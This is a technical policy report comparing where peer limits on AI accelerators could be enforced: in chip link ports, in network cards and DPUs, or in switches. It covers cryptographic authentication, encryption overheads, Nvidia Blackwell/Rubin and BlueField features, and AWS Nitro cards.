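# Where to enforce limits on which AI chips may connect: link ports, network cards or switches

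## What a peer limit is and how data travels between AI chips

A peer limit restricts which other AI chips, or how many, an AI chip may exchange data with at high speed. These chips, called accelerators, are processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a leading AI model in a useful time takes many thousands of accelerators, connected so tightly that they work as one machine. Since 2023, US officials and researchers have discussed limiting these connections so that customers could own accelerators and run them at full speed in small groups, but could not combine the groups into a large system.

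The rule has to be enforced somewhere in the hardware, which could be the accelerator's own links to its neighbours, the network cards that connect servers, or the switches that pass data along. The choice matters because the operator (the organisation that owns or runs the cluster) has physical access to all of this equipment and may have good reason to get round the rule.

### Why training takes so many connected chips

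Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over a long series of steps. One obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. Executive Order 14110, a US order of October 2023 that the next administration revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of that period, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need just under twelve days if they never had to wait, but in practice they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

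Memory is the other obstacle, because a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 holds 80 GB. Developers therefore split the model across accelerators, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within each step. Developers also run many copies of the model on different data. In each step, every copy produces a gradient, a list with one proposed correction for each weight, and the accelerators must average the gradients from all the copies before starting the next step.

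For the same model, each training step also has to move a 200 GB gradient. At 450 GB/s, roughly what an H100 can send over its direct links, that takes under half a second. Over a 50 GB/s network card it takes four seconds. At 1 GB/s it takes 200 seconds, and over 100,000 steps the transfers alone take 231 days. A peer limit relies on this slowdown, though the figures are crude because real clusters spread the traffic over many links and overlap it with computing. Some methods also need much less communication, and O'Gara and colleagues expect them to become a larger problem for any limit of this kind.

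### What the rule restricts and what it leaves alone

An accelerator under a peer limit can exchange data with approved partners at full speed, but with everything else only at a very low rate or not at all. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit.

In a fixed set, the accelerators form a pod, a group with fast links inside it and slow links or none to the outside. Each chip is authorised to connect only to the others in its pod. A root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds secret keys, authenticates the connections. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip on the pod or altered firmware (a component's low-level code, which the manufacturer must normally sign), and stop working if a test fails.

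An adjustable cap limits how many partners a chip can have without fixing in advance which chips they are. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks a partner's identity before exchanging data. It also counts its partners to stay within the cap, which only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change. If the regulator lowers the cap, the chip cuts enough connections to meet it.

The adjustable cap is more convenient than a fixed set of peers, but it needs a channel for raising the cap, and an attacker can try to forge the message that does so. A fixed set gives an attacker less to forge, but accelerators in large clusters fail fairly often, and a replacement chip is not in the set.

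A cap on link speed is easy to confuse with a peer limit. The cap slows a chip's connections regardless of what is at the other end, as with the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. The owner may still connect as many chips as it likes, and a laboratory with eight chips faces the same slowdown as a company with 80,000.

A cap on total computation counts operations, however many chips perform them. The EU AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, also describes a hardware version in which chips halt after a set number of operations. A peer limit restricts which chips may connect and doesn't count operations. Under a limit of 72, the owner of 72 H100s could run them at full speed indefinitely,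 but reaching 10^26 operations would take about 44 years. The limit therefore works by making a large run impractically slow.

Executive Order 14110 also contained something closer to a peer limit. According to Ansari, it required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. The threshold depended on how much computing power a fast network connected, but operators who exceeded it only had to report the cluster and could keep building.

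### Two routes for one block of data

A training cluster contains two networks. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or rack. It is very fast but covers only short distances, and Nvidia's version is called NVLink. The scale-out network connects servers and racks across the data centre over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and is slower. Both usually rely on switches, separate devices that forward data between many ports, but each network uses a different kind.

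Suppose accelerator A has finished part of a step and holds a block of gradients that another accelerator needs. If that other accelerator, B, is in the same rack, the block takes the scale-up network:

1. The program running on A writes the block to an address that belongs to B's memory.
2. A's link port, the circuit on the accelerator that runs its direct chip-to-chip links, picks up the data. The port's logic, the link controller, splits the block into packets and marks each with its destination.
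3. A scale-up switch reads the destination and forwards each packet out of the port that leads to B.
4. B's link port checks the packets for errors and puts the data into B's memory.

The block never passes through a network card or the server's main processor (the CPU). Some designs have no switch either. Google's TPUs, for example, have links that run straight from chip to chip.

Now suppose that the accelerator waiting for the block is C, in a different rack. The scale-up cables do not reach that far, so the block leaves by another exit:

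1. A's network interface controller, or NIC, fetches the block from A's memory over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between components inside a server.
2. The NIC wraps the data in network packets, addresses them to C's NIC and sends them to a leaf switch, the kind of scale-out switch that NICs plug into.
3. The leaf switch passes the packets up to a spine switch, which connects only to leaf switches. The spine switch passes them down to the leaf switch that serves C. (If both NICs plug into the same leaf switch, the packets skip the spine.)
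4. C's NIC unpacks the data and writes it over PCIe into C's memory.

NICs come in several types, all of which sit at the same point on the data's route. A data processing unit (DPU), such as Nvidia's BlueField, is a NIC with its own processors and operating system. SuperNIC is Nvidia's name for a NIC designed for traffic between accelerators in different servers.

The block travels to B through link ports and to C through NICs, and the two routes share only the accelerators at the ends. This separation causes most of the difficulty in placing a peer limit.

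### An example cluster

The placements can be compared using an example cluster of 16 racks with 72 accelerators each, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Every accelerator has one NIC. Each rack has nine trays of scale-up switches, and every accelerator has a link to every tray in its rack, so any two accelerators in a rack are one switch apart. The scale-out switches have 64 ports each.

| Part | Number | Arithmetic |
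|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,152 | 16 racks × 72 |
| NICs | 1,152 | one for each accelerator |
| Scale-up switch trays | 144 | 16 racks × 9 |
| Leaf switches | 36 | 1,152 NICs ÷ 32 downward ports |
| Spine switches | 32 | one for each upward port of a leaf switch |

Each leaf switch uses half of its 64 ports for NICs and half for the spine, so that as much data can leave the switch as enter it. Its 32 upward cables go to 32 different spine switches, each of which has 36 ports in use, one for each leaf switch. Eighteen spine switches would have enough ports (36 × 32 ÷ 64), but each leaf switch's 32 cables could not be divided evenly among them. Four racks have 288 NICs, which fill exactly nine leaf switches, so some leaf switches serve parts of two racks.

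The cluster has 212 pieces of switching equipment (68 scale-out switches and 144 scale-up trays), compared with 1,152 accelerators and 1,152 NICs. This layout is an example. Real operators use various topologies and mix suppliers, and a frontier cluster is perhaps a hundred times larger. If every accelerator ran at an H100's peak speed without interruption, this cluster would take two years and nine months to reach 10^26 operations.

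### Where the idea came from

The idea entered US policy through export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips abroad. In the same document, it invited ideas on whether a technical feature could stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers, so that products with the feature could be exempt.

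In BIS's example, a product might contain up to 256 accelerators, together with their CPUs and NICs, and communicate with anything outside this set at no more than 1 GB/s. Each device in the set would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in its own tamperproof root of trust. Small and medium-sized training would go on as before. BIS wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, timing and demand.

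In the example, BIS would have accepted the 1 GB/s ceiling in just one direction, in or out. It gave no reason, but averaging gradients needs traffic both ways, so limiting one direction may be enough to disrupt a joint training run. The 256 accelerators would fill three racks of the example cluster and part of a fourth, where they would take up 40 accelerators. Approved traffic would therefore have to cross the scale-out network, and something on that network would have to distinguish it from other traffic. A set of exactly 72 is simpler because it fills one rack, and the scale-up cabling already ends at the rack's edge. As long as nobody extends that cabling, the limit has to be enforced only on the scale-out network.

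The name "fixed set" dates from January 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of governance mechanisms built into hardware. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, credit that study with the concept of a pre-configured set of chips with limited bandwidth to the outside, although the BIS example already had both elements. The same month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a more general approach, in which every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module able to support various rules (CNAS 2024).

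In February 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, took up the idea under the heading of "compute caps", a slightly confusing label for a rule that counts no computation. They proposed unrestricted bandwidth among a pre-authorised number of chips and very little beyond it, as a more targeted alternative to denying people chips altogether. They did not claim to know the right bandwidth for outside traffic, and they warned that a limit could hamper workloads that have nothing to do with frontier AI. They also called the whole family of technical enforcement methods "highly speculative". (Scher and Thiergart proposed pods of a similar kind later that year.)

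No shipped product appears to enforce a peer limit for governance, though the evidence is indirect because nobody seems to have published a search of product catalogues. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated hardware-embedded enforcement as a class among the least mature mechanisms, judging each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state. Cloud companies routinely divide their networks so that one customer's machines cannot reach another's, but they can remove the division at any time, so it restricts only their customers.

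### Three places to put the rule

O'Gara and colleagues do not settle where to enforce the limit. They consider the software that operators already use to manage clusters, which has the most complete information about what connects to what, but doubt that a regulator could rely on it without inviting cheap tampering. The remaining options are the hardware and firmware of the accelerator's link ports, the NICs (including DPUs and SuperNICs), and the switches of either network. In *Part II* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider the NIC a promising place for enforcement, partly because companies other than the accelerator's maker might be able to build the modified NIC.

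Hardware has less information about a cluster than management software does. O'Gara and colleagues point out that NICs and switches have information only about the devices directly attached to them. A list of approved partners is therefore much easier to enforce than a limit on the size of the whole cluster, because a single device can check a name against a list but cannot observe the cluster's size. To limit cluster size despite this, they suggest encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator and issuing decryption keys only for the permitted number of chips.

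This report compares placements first by which of the two routes each covers and what traffic bypasses it, and then by how each deals with tampering. Tamper-evident equipment shows afterwards that someone opened it, while tamper-responsive equipment erases its keys or disables itself when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking claims about past use, but want a tamper response for promises about the future, because an operator that no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break the seal. A regulator may also want attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code or settings it is running.

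The remaining questions are more commercial. Which companies would have to cooperate, and how many? Can the operator replace a failed part without breaking the limit or waiting for permission? Can the rule apply to clusters that are already installed, or only to equipment not yet built?

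## The case for the accelerator's own link ports

A good reason to enforce the rule in the accelerator's own link ports is that the accelerator is much harder to do without than a particular network card. An operator that dislikes a rule in its network cards can look for different ones. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The accelerator is the part the operator wanted in the first place, and very few companies can design a competitive one.

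The rule would also stay with the chip. If a customer resells its accelerators or smuggles them abroad, the new owner can use any cables, NICs and switches, and the chips will still exchange data only with approved partners. The regulator does not have to know where the chips are. Petrie and Aarne add that if the checking circuit is on the main die, the factory prints it from the same mask as the rest of the chip, so nobody can divert some of the chips before a later assembly step adds the check.

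Finally, the port can encrypt each packet before it leaves the chip, so the cables and switches outside carry nothing readable. An attacker would then have to attack the chip itself to get the keys, probably with specialised laboratory equipment.

Link ports carry only the scale-up network's traffic, and traffic to other racks leaves through the accelerator's PCIe port. The best version of the case therefore puts limits on both kinds of port. O'Gara and colleagues propose something close to this, encrypting everything an accelerator sends out. The chip's maker would have to build in either measure, and a new design takes years.

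### How a port could refuse a peer

Suppose accelerators A and B share a direct link, and the rule confines A to a pod of 72. The ports could combine standard cryptographic methods as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker fuses a private key into each accelerator and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot produce one.
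2. Whoever has authority over the pod gives A a list of its approved partners' public keys.
3. When A and B power up, their ports exchange test signals until the link carries bits reliably. For now, the link controller lets through only the messages needed for authentication.
4. A sends B a random number. B signs it and returns the signature with its public key. A checks the signature and looks for the key on its list, and B tests A in the same way. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer is useless.
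5. The ports agree on a session key, a temporary key for this connection. In the usual method, called Diffie–Hellman, each side sends a number computed from a secret. Both sides can then work out the same key, but an eavesdropper who saw both numbers cannot. Each port signs its number so that nobody in between can substitute another.
6. The controller loads the session key and opens the link to data. It encrypts each packet and adds a tag that only a holder of the key can compute, and the receiving port discards any packet with a wrong tag.
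7. If a signature is bad or a key is not on the list, the controller loads no session key. The link stays closed, or runs at whatever low rate the rule allows.

The identity key already exists in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU, and no software, firmware or host computer ever has access to it.

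An operator could let B answer the challenge and then use a device spliced into the cable to redirect the packets to an unapproved chip. If the link used a session key, that chip could not decrypt the packets, and A would discard anything it sent back.

Switches complicate this because, in the example cluster, A reaches B only through a scale-up switch. A could authenticate B through the switch, which would then read only the address on each packet. A could instead authenticate the switch and rely on it to check B, but that moves enforcement out of the accelerator.

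Authentication through the switch has a drawback, because modern switches also add up gradients from many accelerators as the data passes, and they cannot do this if the data is encrypted. Nvidia (2026), in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, claims that this feature can reduce the traffic for averaging gradients by up to half. Petrie and Aarne propose making the switch another trusted device, which decrypts the data, does the sum and encrypts the result.

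Checking each partner also does not limit the size of a cluster. Accelerators can average their gradients in a ring of any length, with each chip exchanging data with only two neighbours. In principle, an adjustable cap of two partners per chip would permit a cluster of 100,000. A fixed set of partners limits cluster size only if all its members have the same list. The ports could ensure this by comparing hashes of their lists (short fingerprints computed from the contents) and refusing to connect if the hashes differ. Every chip within reach of A's fast links would then have the same list of 72 chips and would have to be on it.

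### Who writes the list, and when

The simplest list is a permanent one, which the maker burns into one-time fuses so that nobody, including the maker, can change it later. Storage is no obstacle, since 71 partners at 32 bytes each need about 2.3 kilobytes. But nobody at the chip factory knows which chips will end up in the same rack, so in practice someone would have to burn the list when assembling the rack.

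Failures are a bigger difficulty. If 3% of accelerators failed each year (an illustrative figure), a rack of 72 would be down to about 64 after four years, with no way to add replacements. The list could include spares from the start, but the operator could then try to run them too. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to update a pod's membership to replace broken hardware.

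A list in firmware makes it easier to replace a failed chip, because the manufacturer can sign a new version that lists the replacement instead. The accelerator would need two protections that Petrie and Aarne describe. Secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and rollback protection rejects versions older than the one recorded in the device's secure memory. Without rollback protection, an operator could go back to an old list.

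If the operator lies about a failure and collects a replacement, it owns 73 working accelerators, but the chips with the new list refuse to connect to the one it reported as failed. Comparing hashes of the lists prevents the operator from keeping half the rack on each list and using all 73 together.

The weak points of a firmware list are the signing key and the operator's freedom to ignore updates. Anyone who steals the key can admit any chip to any pod. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each update, which makes theft harder. But if a regulator wants to shrink a pod, the operator can decline to install the new list.

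A list that expires unless a regulator renews its licence would solve that problem. Under the offline licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip stops operating after a set amount of computation until a regulator issues a new licence. A milder licence could cover only the list of chips an accelerator may connect to. When it expired, the fast links would close and each accelerator would keep working on its own. The regulator could shrink a pod or exclude a stolen chip by declining to renew the licence.

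The chip would need a clock or counter that the operator cannot reset, and a late renewal could interrupt an expensive training run. The licence also gives its issuer lasting power over other people's computers, which foreign customers in particular may not accept. Still, renewal by licence looks like the most useful option against an unwilling operator, because the regulator cannot reliably withdraw permission with a permanent list or one in firmware. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a remotely adjustable list that moderately well-resourced attackers could not easily bypass.

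### A protocol for forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne have worked out how a whole group of devices could establish encrypted connections. Each device in their design has a guarantee processor, a small processor that checks rules on behalf of outside parties. It could be on the accelerator's die, beside it, or in a NIC. Their encrypted cluster formation protocol has seven steps:

1. The cluster's planned connections are declared as a directed graph, a map of which device may send data to which, with a unique ID for each device.
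2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external governance system that must first approve the connections, or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads the key into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
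6. The recipients decrypt their copies. They may also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

An external approval service receives every request, so it can count a cluster's members and refuse the 73rd, which a port cannot do alone. It can also set limits on bandwidth or time. But the operator has to disclose its layout before each workload, and no new cluster can start while the service is down. Petrie and Aarne consider the disclosure useful for international agreements. They add that a central service would reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could become significant in very large clusters. If every accelerator in the example cluster sent data to every other, the accelerators would have to encrypt about 1.3 million copies of session keys (1,152 × 1,151).

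A local table of keys lets a cluster start without contacting anyone. Petrie and Aarne expect the accelerator's manufacturer to supply the table in most cases, and they note that Nvidia already supports offline checks of a device's attestation. However, if the table contains the key of every genuine Nvidia chip, an accelerator can use it to verify only that a partner is genuine. To impose a peer limit, someone has to restrict the table to the keys of chips in the pod and decide who may change it.

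The protocol gives each sender one session key, which it shares with all its recipients. This suits AI training, where an accelerator often sends the same block to many others, because it can encrypt the block just once. But the cipher is symmetric, so the key that decrypts a message can also create one. In a rack where all 72 accelerators exchange data, each holds the session keys of the other 71. An attacker who extracts the keys from one chip can read the whole rack's traffic and forge messages from any accelerator in it. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent. That would expose forgeries afterwards but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

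A separate key for each pair would limit this damage, but it would do less to protect a peer limit, because even a few compromised chips could act as bridges between pods, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Once a pod has averaged its gradients, any one of its accelerators can obtain the result and pass it to a compromised chip in another pod. In the example cluster, 16 compromised chips out of 1,152 could connect all 16 racks.

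### What encryption costs

Encryption in the link port has to keep up with some of the fastest connections in the data centre. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate how much computation this would take for an H100 by counting operations. The cipher, AES-256, runs 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Computing the authentication tags adds about half as many again, for a total of 75. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10^15 operations on 8-bit integers that an H100 can perform each second.

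| Connection | Traffic | Operations per second for encryption | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 900 × 10^9 × 75 = 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 128 × 10^9 × 75 = 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

Both bandwidths are totals for the two directions, which is correct here because a chip has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses 3,000 GB/s, the H100's memory bandwidth, which would give 11%. Their stated result of 0.5% fits the 128 GB/s they give for PCIe elsewhere.

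These percentages are a guide to how much silicon and energy encryption might need. They are not estimates of how much it would slow the chip, because the H100 reaches its peak rate only when multiplying matrices, and a real design would give encryption its own circuits.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts a customer's data, including the NVLink traffic, so that the owner of the machine cannot read it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured how much this mode slows a server with eight Blackwell GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with the mode on and then off. Running a trained model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. In Nvidia's own tests of a newer Blackwell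 server, a different model lost between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load.

Training slowed down more. Asad and Grunseid found that it lost 10 to 13% of its throughput on eight GPUs, and they attribute all of the loss to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. A developer would need 11 to 15% more hardware to do the same work. This result is more relevant to a peer limit, and it suggests that operators would lose more than the estimated 3%. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support.

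A peer limit might work with less encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random sample of the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional authentication challenges, but expect these to be less secure.

### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin provide

O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 had encryption circuits for PCIe, and expected that later chips might need them for NVLink too. Nvidia has since added them. On Hopper, the H100's generation, Nvidia's protected mode for eight-GPU servers leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* says this was done to improve performance.

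Blackwell removes the need for that compromise. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode that encrypts NVLink traffic while up to eight GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the host cannot read. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have cryptographic hardware that works at close to full speed. The hardware reached customers before the software did. One user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential machine with eight GPUs, and a user could confirm that encryption worked only after a later driver release.

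Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia says the rack encrypts traffic between GPUs, between GPUs and CPUs, and over PCIe. Customers can also use attestation to check the rack's processors, NICs, firmware and drivers against reference values from Nvidia. The protected area is already the size of the pod in the example cluster.

Some of the authentication technology also exists. Nvidia's GPUs start only with firmware that the company has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The driver, running on the CPU, then agrees on a session key with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange.

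### What a peer limit would still need

Confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's owner, whereas a peer limit has to bind the owner. The owner can currently leave the confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid switched the mode with a single bit in each GPU. To enforce a peer limit, the maker would have to require authentication on every fast connection and remove the option to leave the mode off.

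The accelerator would also need a list of approved partners and a rule for rejecting genuine chips that are not on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no such list, and neither does Nvidia's account of Rubin. Firmware might be able to provide some of the missing logic. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, which they consider a promising place for governance checks. Whether those processors could make the link hardware reject a partner depends on a proprietary design.

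Attestation does not fill the gap. It lets an outside party verify a machine before sending it secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, and Nvidia says it typically happens once, at startup. An operator that trains its own model does not need anyone else's secrets, so failing the check has little effect on it. Nvidia's confidential mode is also not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

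Verifying a whole pod is also difficult. O'Gara and colleagues ask how anyone could attest a fixed set remotely and detect changes to it, and how to identify devices from different manufacturers within one system. Nvidia's engineers are working on a similar problem. The summary of a June talk by Nertney and Gilson (2026) describes the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system, and of tying separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, an unapproved device forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer.

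O'Gara and colleagues warn that operators could avoid a restriction on direct links by sending data over PCIe through the CPU, though more slowly, and suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a deterrent. But PCIe is also the normal route to the NIC, so the delay would slow permitted traffic too. Nvidia's PCIe encryption does not restrict where data goes, because it ends inside the customer's virtual machine, where the customer's software can forward the data anywhere.

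To control this route from the die, an accelerator would have to encrypt data for a particular accelerator in another rack before the network card received it. In Nvidia's Rubin design, the network card encrypts traffic between racks.

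## The case for network cards and data processing units

Anything an accelerator sends to another rack has to leave through a network card, even if it goes through the CPU first. Sending data through the CPU can therefore bypass a limit in the link ports, but not one in the card. Recent cards can encrypt data at full speed, and many contain programmable processors, so much of the hardware that a peer limit needs already exists.

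The card is also a separate product, so a company other than the accelerator's maker can design one without knowing how the accelerator works inside. This might be faster than adding new circuits to the accelerators themselves, which Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate might take one to four years across all leading designs.

A limit in the network card cannot restrict scale-up traffic, which does not pass through the card. Enforcing limits there therefore works best when each pod consists of whole racks, because traffic between pods must then pass through two cards, one at each end.

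### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne use "interlock" to mean a governance component on the accelerator's main data path. In their full design, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock. A guarantee processor can read what passes through, block it, or encrypt outgoing data so that only certain recipients can read it. The processor also controls key exchange, so it has a clear record of which devices the accelerator can communicate with.

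In this design, the guarantee processor does not rely on the accelerator's firmware or self-reports, so the accelerator's maker has to disclose less about the chip, and engineers can adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly. A small separate processor is also easier to audit, since its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator maker's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote.

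*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks from outside the chip rely on inference about what the chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. Mechanisms on the chip have direct access to its code and data, but they depend on hardware security that has severe unsolved problems. The reliance on inference matters less for a peer limit than for most rules, because a peer limit depends on where data goes, not on what the accelerator computed, and a NIC needs the destination of every packet anyway.

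An interlock could be part of the accelerator's die, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate device that relays network traffic. The closer it is to the die, the faster it has to be. The PCIe route to the NIC is far slower than NVLink or the accelerator's connection to its own memory, so an interlock at the NIC would not need to be as fast.

Petrie and Aarne call the NIC a promising place for an interlock because it is on the main path between servers, has processors and encryption circuits, and can read the accelerator's memory directly. Operators can also swap one maker's card for another's, as Amazon has done. The drawback is that a component on the data path has to keep up with each new generation of network, whereas a device that only takes measurements can stay in use longer.

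Today's NIC is an incomplete interlock because data can also leave the accelerator through the scale-up links, or through an unrestricted network card that an operator might plug into a spare PCIe slot. Petrie and Aarne note that the trays of an NVL72 rack have eight slots for drives, which may not all be in use. Their design puts the accelerator and the interlock in one tamper-resistant enclosure, with the interlock as the only exit. Ansari considers a guarantee processor in this position easier to harden physically, but also a single point of failure.

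### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon already uses network cards to control servers that run its customers' software. Its cloud division, AWS, rents out servers as EC2, and AWS (2024) says that every EC2 server launched since the beginning of 2018 has run on its Nitro System.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a Nitro card as a self-contained computer, with a chip and firmware that Amazon designed. It connects over PCIe to the server's main board, where the customer's programs run. The cards handle all access to the outside network, even for "bare metal" customers, who rent a whole machine and control its operating system. These customers can request that the card send data, but they cannot reprogram it.

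The startup sequence protects this separation. The main card first checks its own firmware. If it finds a change, it does not decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the machine out of service. Meanwhile, a security chip on the main board holds the CPUs in reset until the card has validated the rest of the server's firmware. The chip then prevents the CPUs from altering that firmware.

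AWS says it can update the cards with signed software while customers' programs continue to run. It also says that recent cards encrypt traffic between compatible servers without slowing it down, and that the keys exist in readable form only in the card's memory, where neither customers nor AWS staff can access them. These are the company's own claims, though an AWS (2026) presentation cites a 2023 review of the architecture by NCC Group, a security firm, as independent support.

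Nitro is good evidence that a card can enforce rules against someone with full control of a server's software. It is much weaker evidence that a card could enforce a peer limit on Amazon itself, because Amazon designs the cards, writes their firmware and has physical access to them. To enforce such a limit, an outside body would need at least a veto over firmware updates.

Petrie and Aarne's main reservation about the NIC concerns the largest cloud companies, which already have their own protocols for configuring clusters and their own hardware for managing and encrypting network traffic. They think these companies could probably replace that hardware with a governance version, but at considerable cost. Adding a peer limit to the cards the companies already run would be cheaper. But a regulator would then depend on hardware designed by the company it was regulating, and would lose much of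 the benefit of a third-party supplier.

### NICs, SuperNICs and DPUs

Buyers outside the cloud giants often use Nvidia's cards, whose current generations are ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4. Nvidia (2026) describes the ConnectX-9 as a SuperNIC that runs at up to 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s) per port, or 100 GB/s. The BlueField-4 is a DPU with the same maximum speed. According to Nvidia's datasheet, it combines the network hardware with 64 Arm processor cores and up to 128 GB of memory, which makes it a fairly powerful server in its own right.

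The kind of card would determine where a peer list is stored and who could change it. On an InfiniBand network, the people who could change it include whoever runs the subnet manager, a central program that configures all the cards and switches.

| | Plain NIC | SuperNIC | DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would hold the peer list | Tables in the packet-handling circuits, under the control of firmware | The same kind of tables; some models add a small programmable processor | The Arm processors, which copy rules into hardware tables |
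| Who could change it | The subnet manager on InfiniBand; usually the server's own software on Ethernet | The same, unless a DPU controls the card | The administrator of the Arm system; the server's administrator could also bypass it in some modes |
| Full line rate? | Yes, if the hardware checks each packet | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, after the first packet of a connection |

The ConnectX-8, the previous generation, has a small RISC-V processor, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems*. The processor might help manage a peer list, but the packet-handling circuits would still have to do the checking.

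Nvidia sells the BlueField-3 both as a DPU and as a "SuperNIC", a name it also uses for ConnectX cards. In the SuperNIC version, the Arm cores, which are the card's main processors, are inactive by default. A regulator that required "a BlueField in every server" could therefore get cards with those cores switched off.

### Closing a BlueField to its host

Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card, including NIC mode and DPU mode. In NIC mode, a BlueField-3 works as an ordinary ConnectX card. In DPU mode, the card's Arm cores control the network traffic of the host (the server that contains the card). At startup in this mode, the host has no network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded its rules.

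That software can examine the first packet of each new connection and then write a rule into the card's hardware switch. Later packets follow the rule without passing through the Arm cores. A peer limit could work the same way, with a slow, careful check once per connection and a fast check on every later packet.

In DPU mode, an administrator on the host can still, by default, change a card to NIC mode with one command and a reset, after which the Arm cores no longer control the traffic. The third mode, Zero Trust, can prevent this. It stops the host from taking ownership of the card's ports, installing firmware on it or using its debugging interfaces, and no command from the host can turn the mode off. Nvidia supports Zero Trust for current clusters, and in July it published *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide for bare-metal servers.

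However, an administrator logged into the card's own Arm system can turn Zero Trust off with one command, and Nvidia lists no way to block this. In a normal data centre that administrator works for the operator, and the mode is meant to protect the data centre from its tenants, as Nitro does. To enforce a peer limit, the maker would have to remove the command or make it require a regulator's signature, and do the same for changes to the list.

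The tool that shuts out the host works only on BlueField devices, according to Nvidia's *mlxprivhost*. Plain InfiniBand adapters have a narrower setting called Secure Host, which stops the host from changing the adapter's configuration.

### One DPU for several cards

Until recently, DPUs often did not control the most important traffic, which runs between accelerators in different racks. Servers used DPUs for storage and general networking, while host software configured the separate NICs that carried the accelerators' traffic. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a feature called BlueField Astra puts those NICs, which Nvidia calls SuperNICs, under the DPU's control. Nvidia says that operators program the rules through a separate port on the DPU and that the SuperNICs enforce them in hardware.

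ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each tray has four 1,600 Gb/s links for its accelerators and an 800 Gb/s link for the DPU, whose memory can move only 275 GB/s. The links total 7,200 Gb/s, or 900 GB/s, so the DPU's processors could not inspect all the traffic even if they did nothing else. The SuperNICs therefore have to do the checking.

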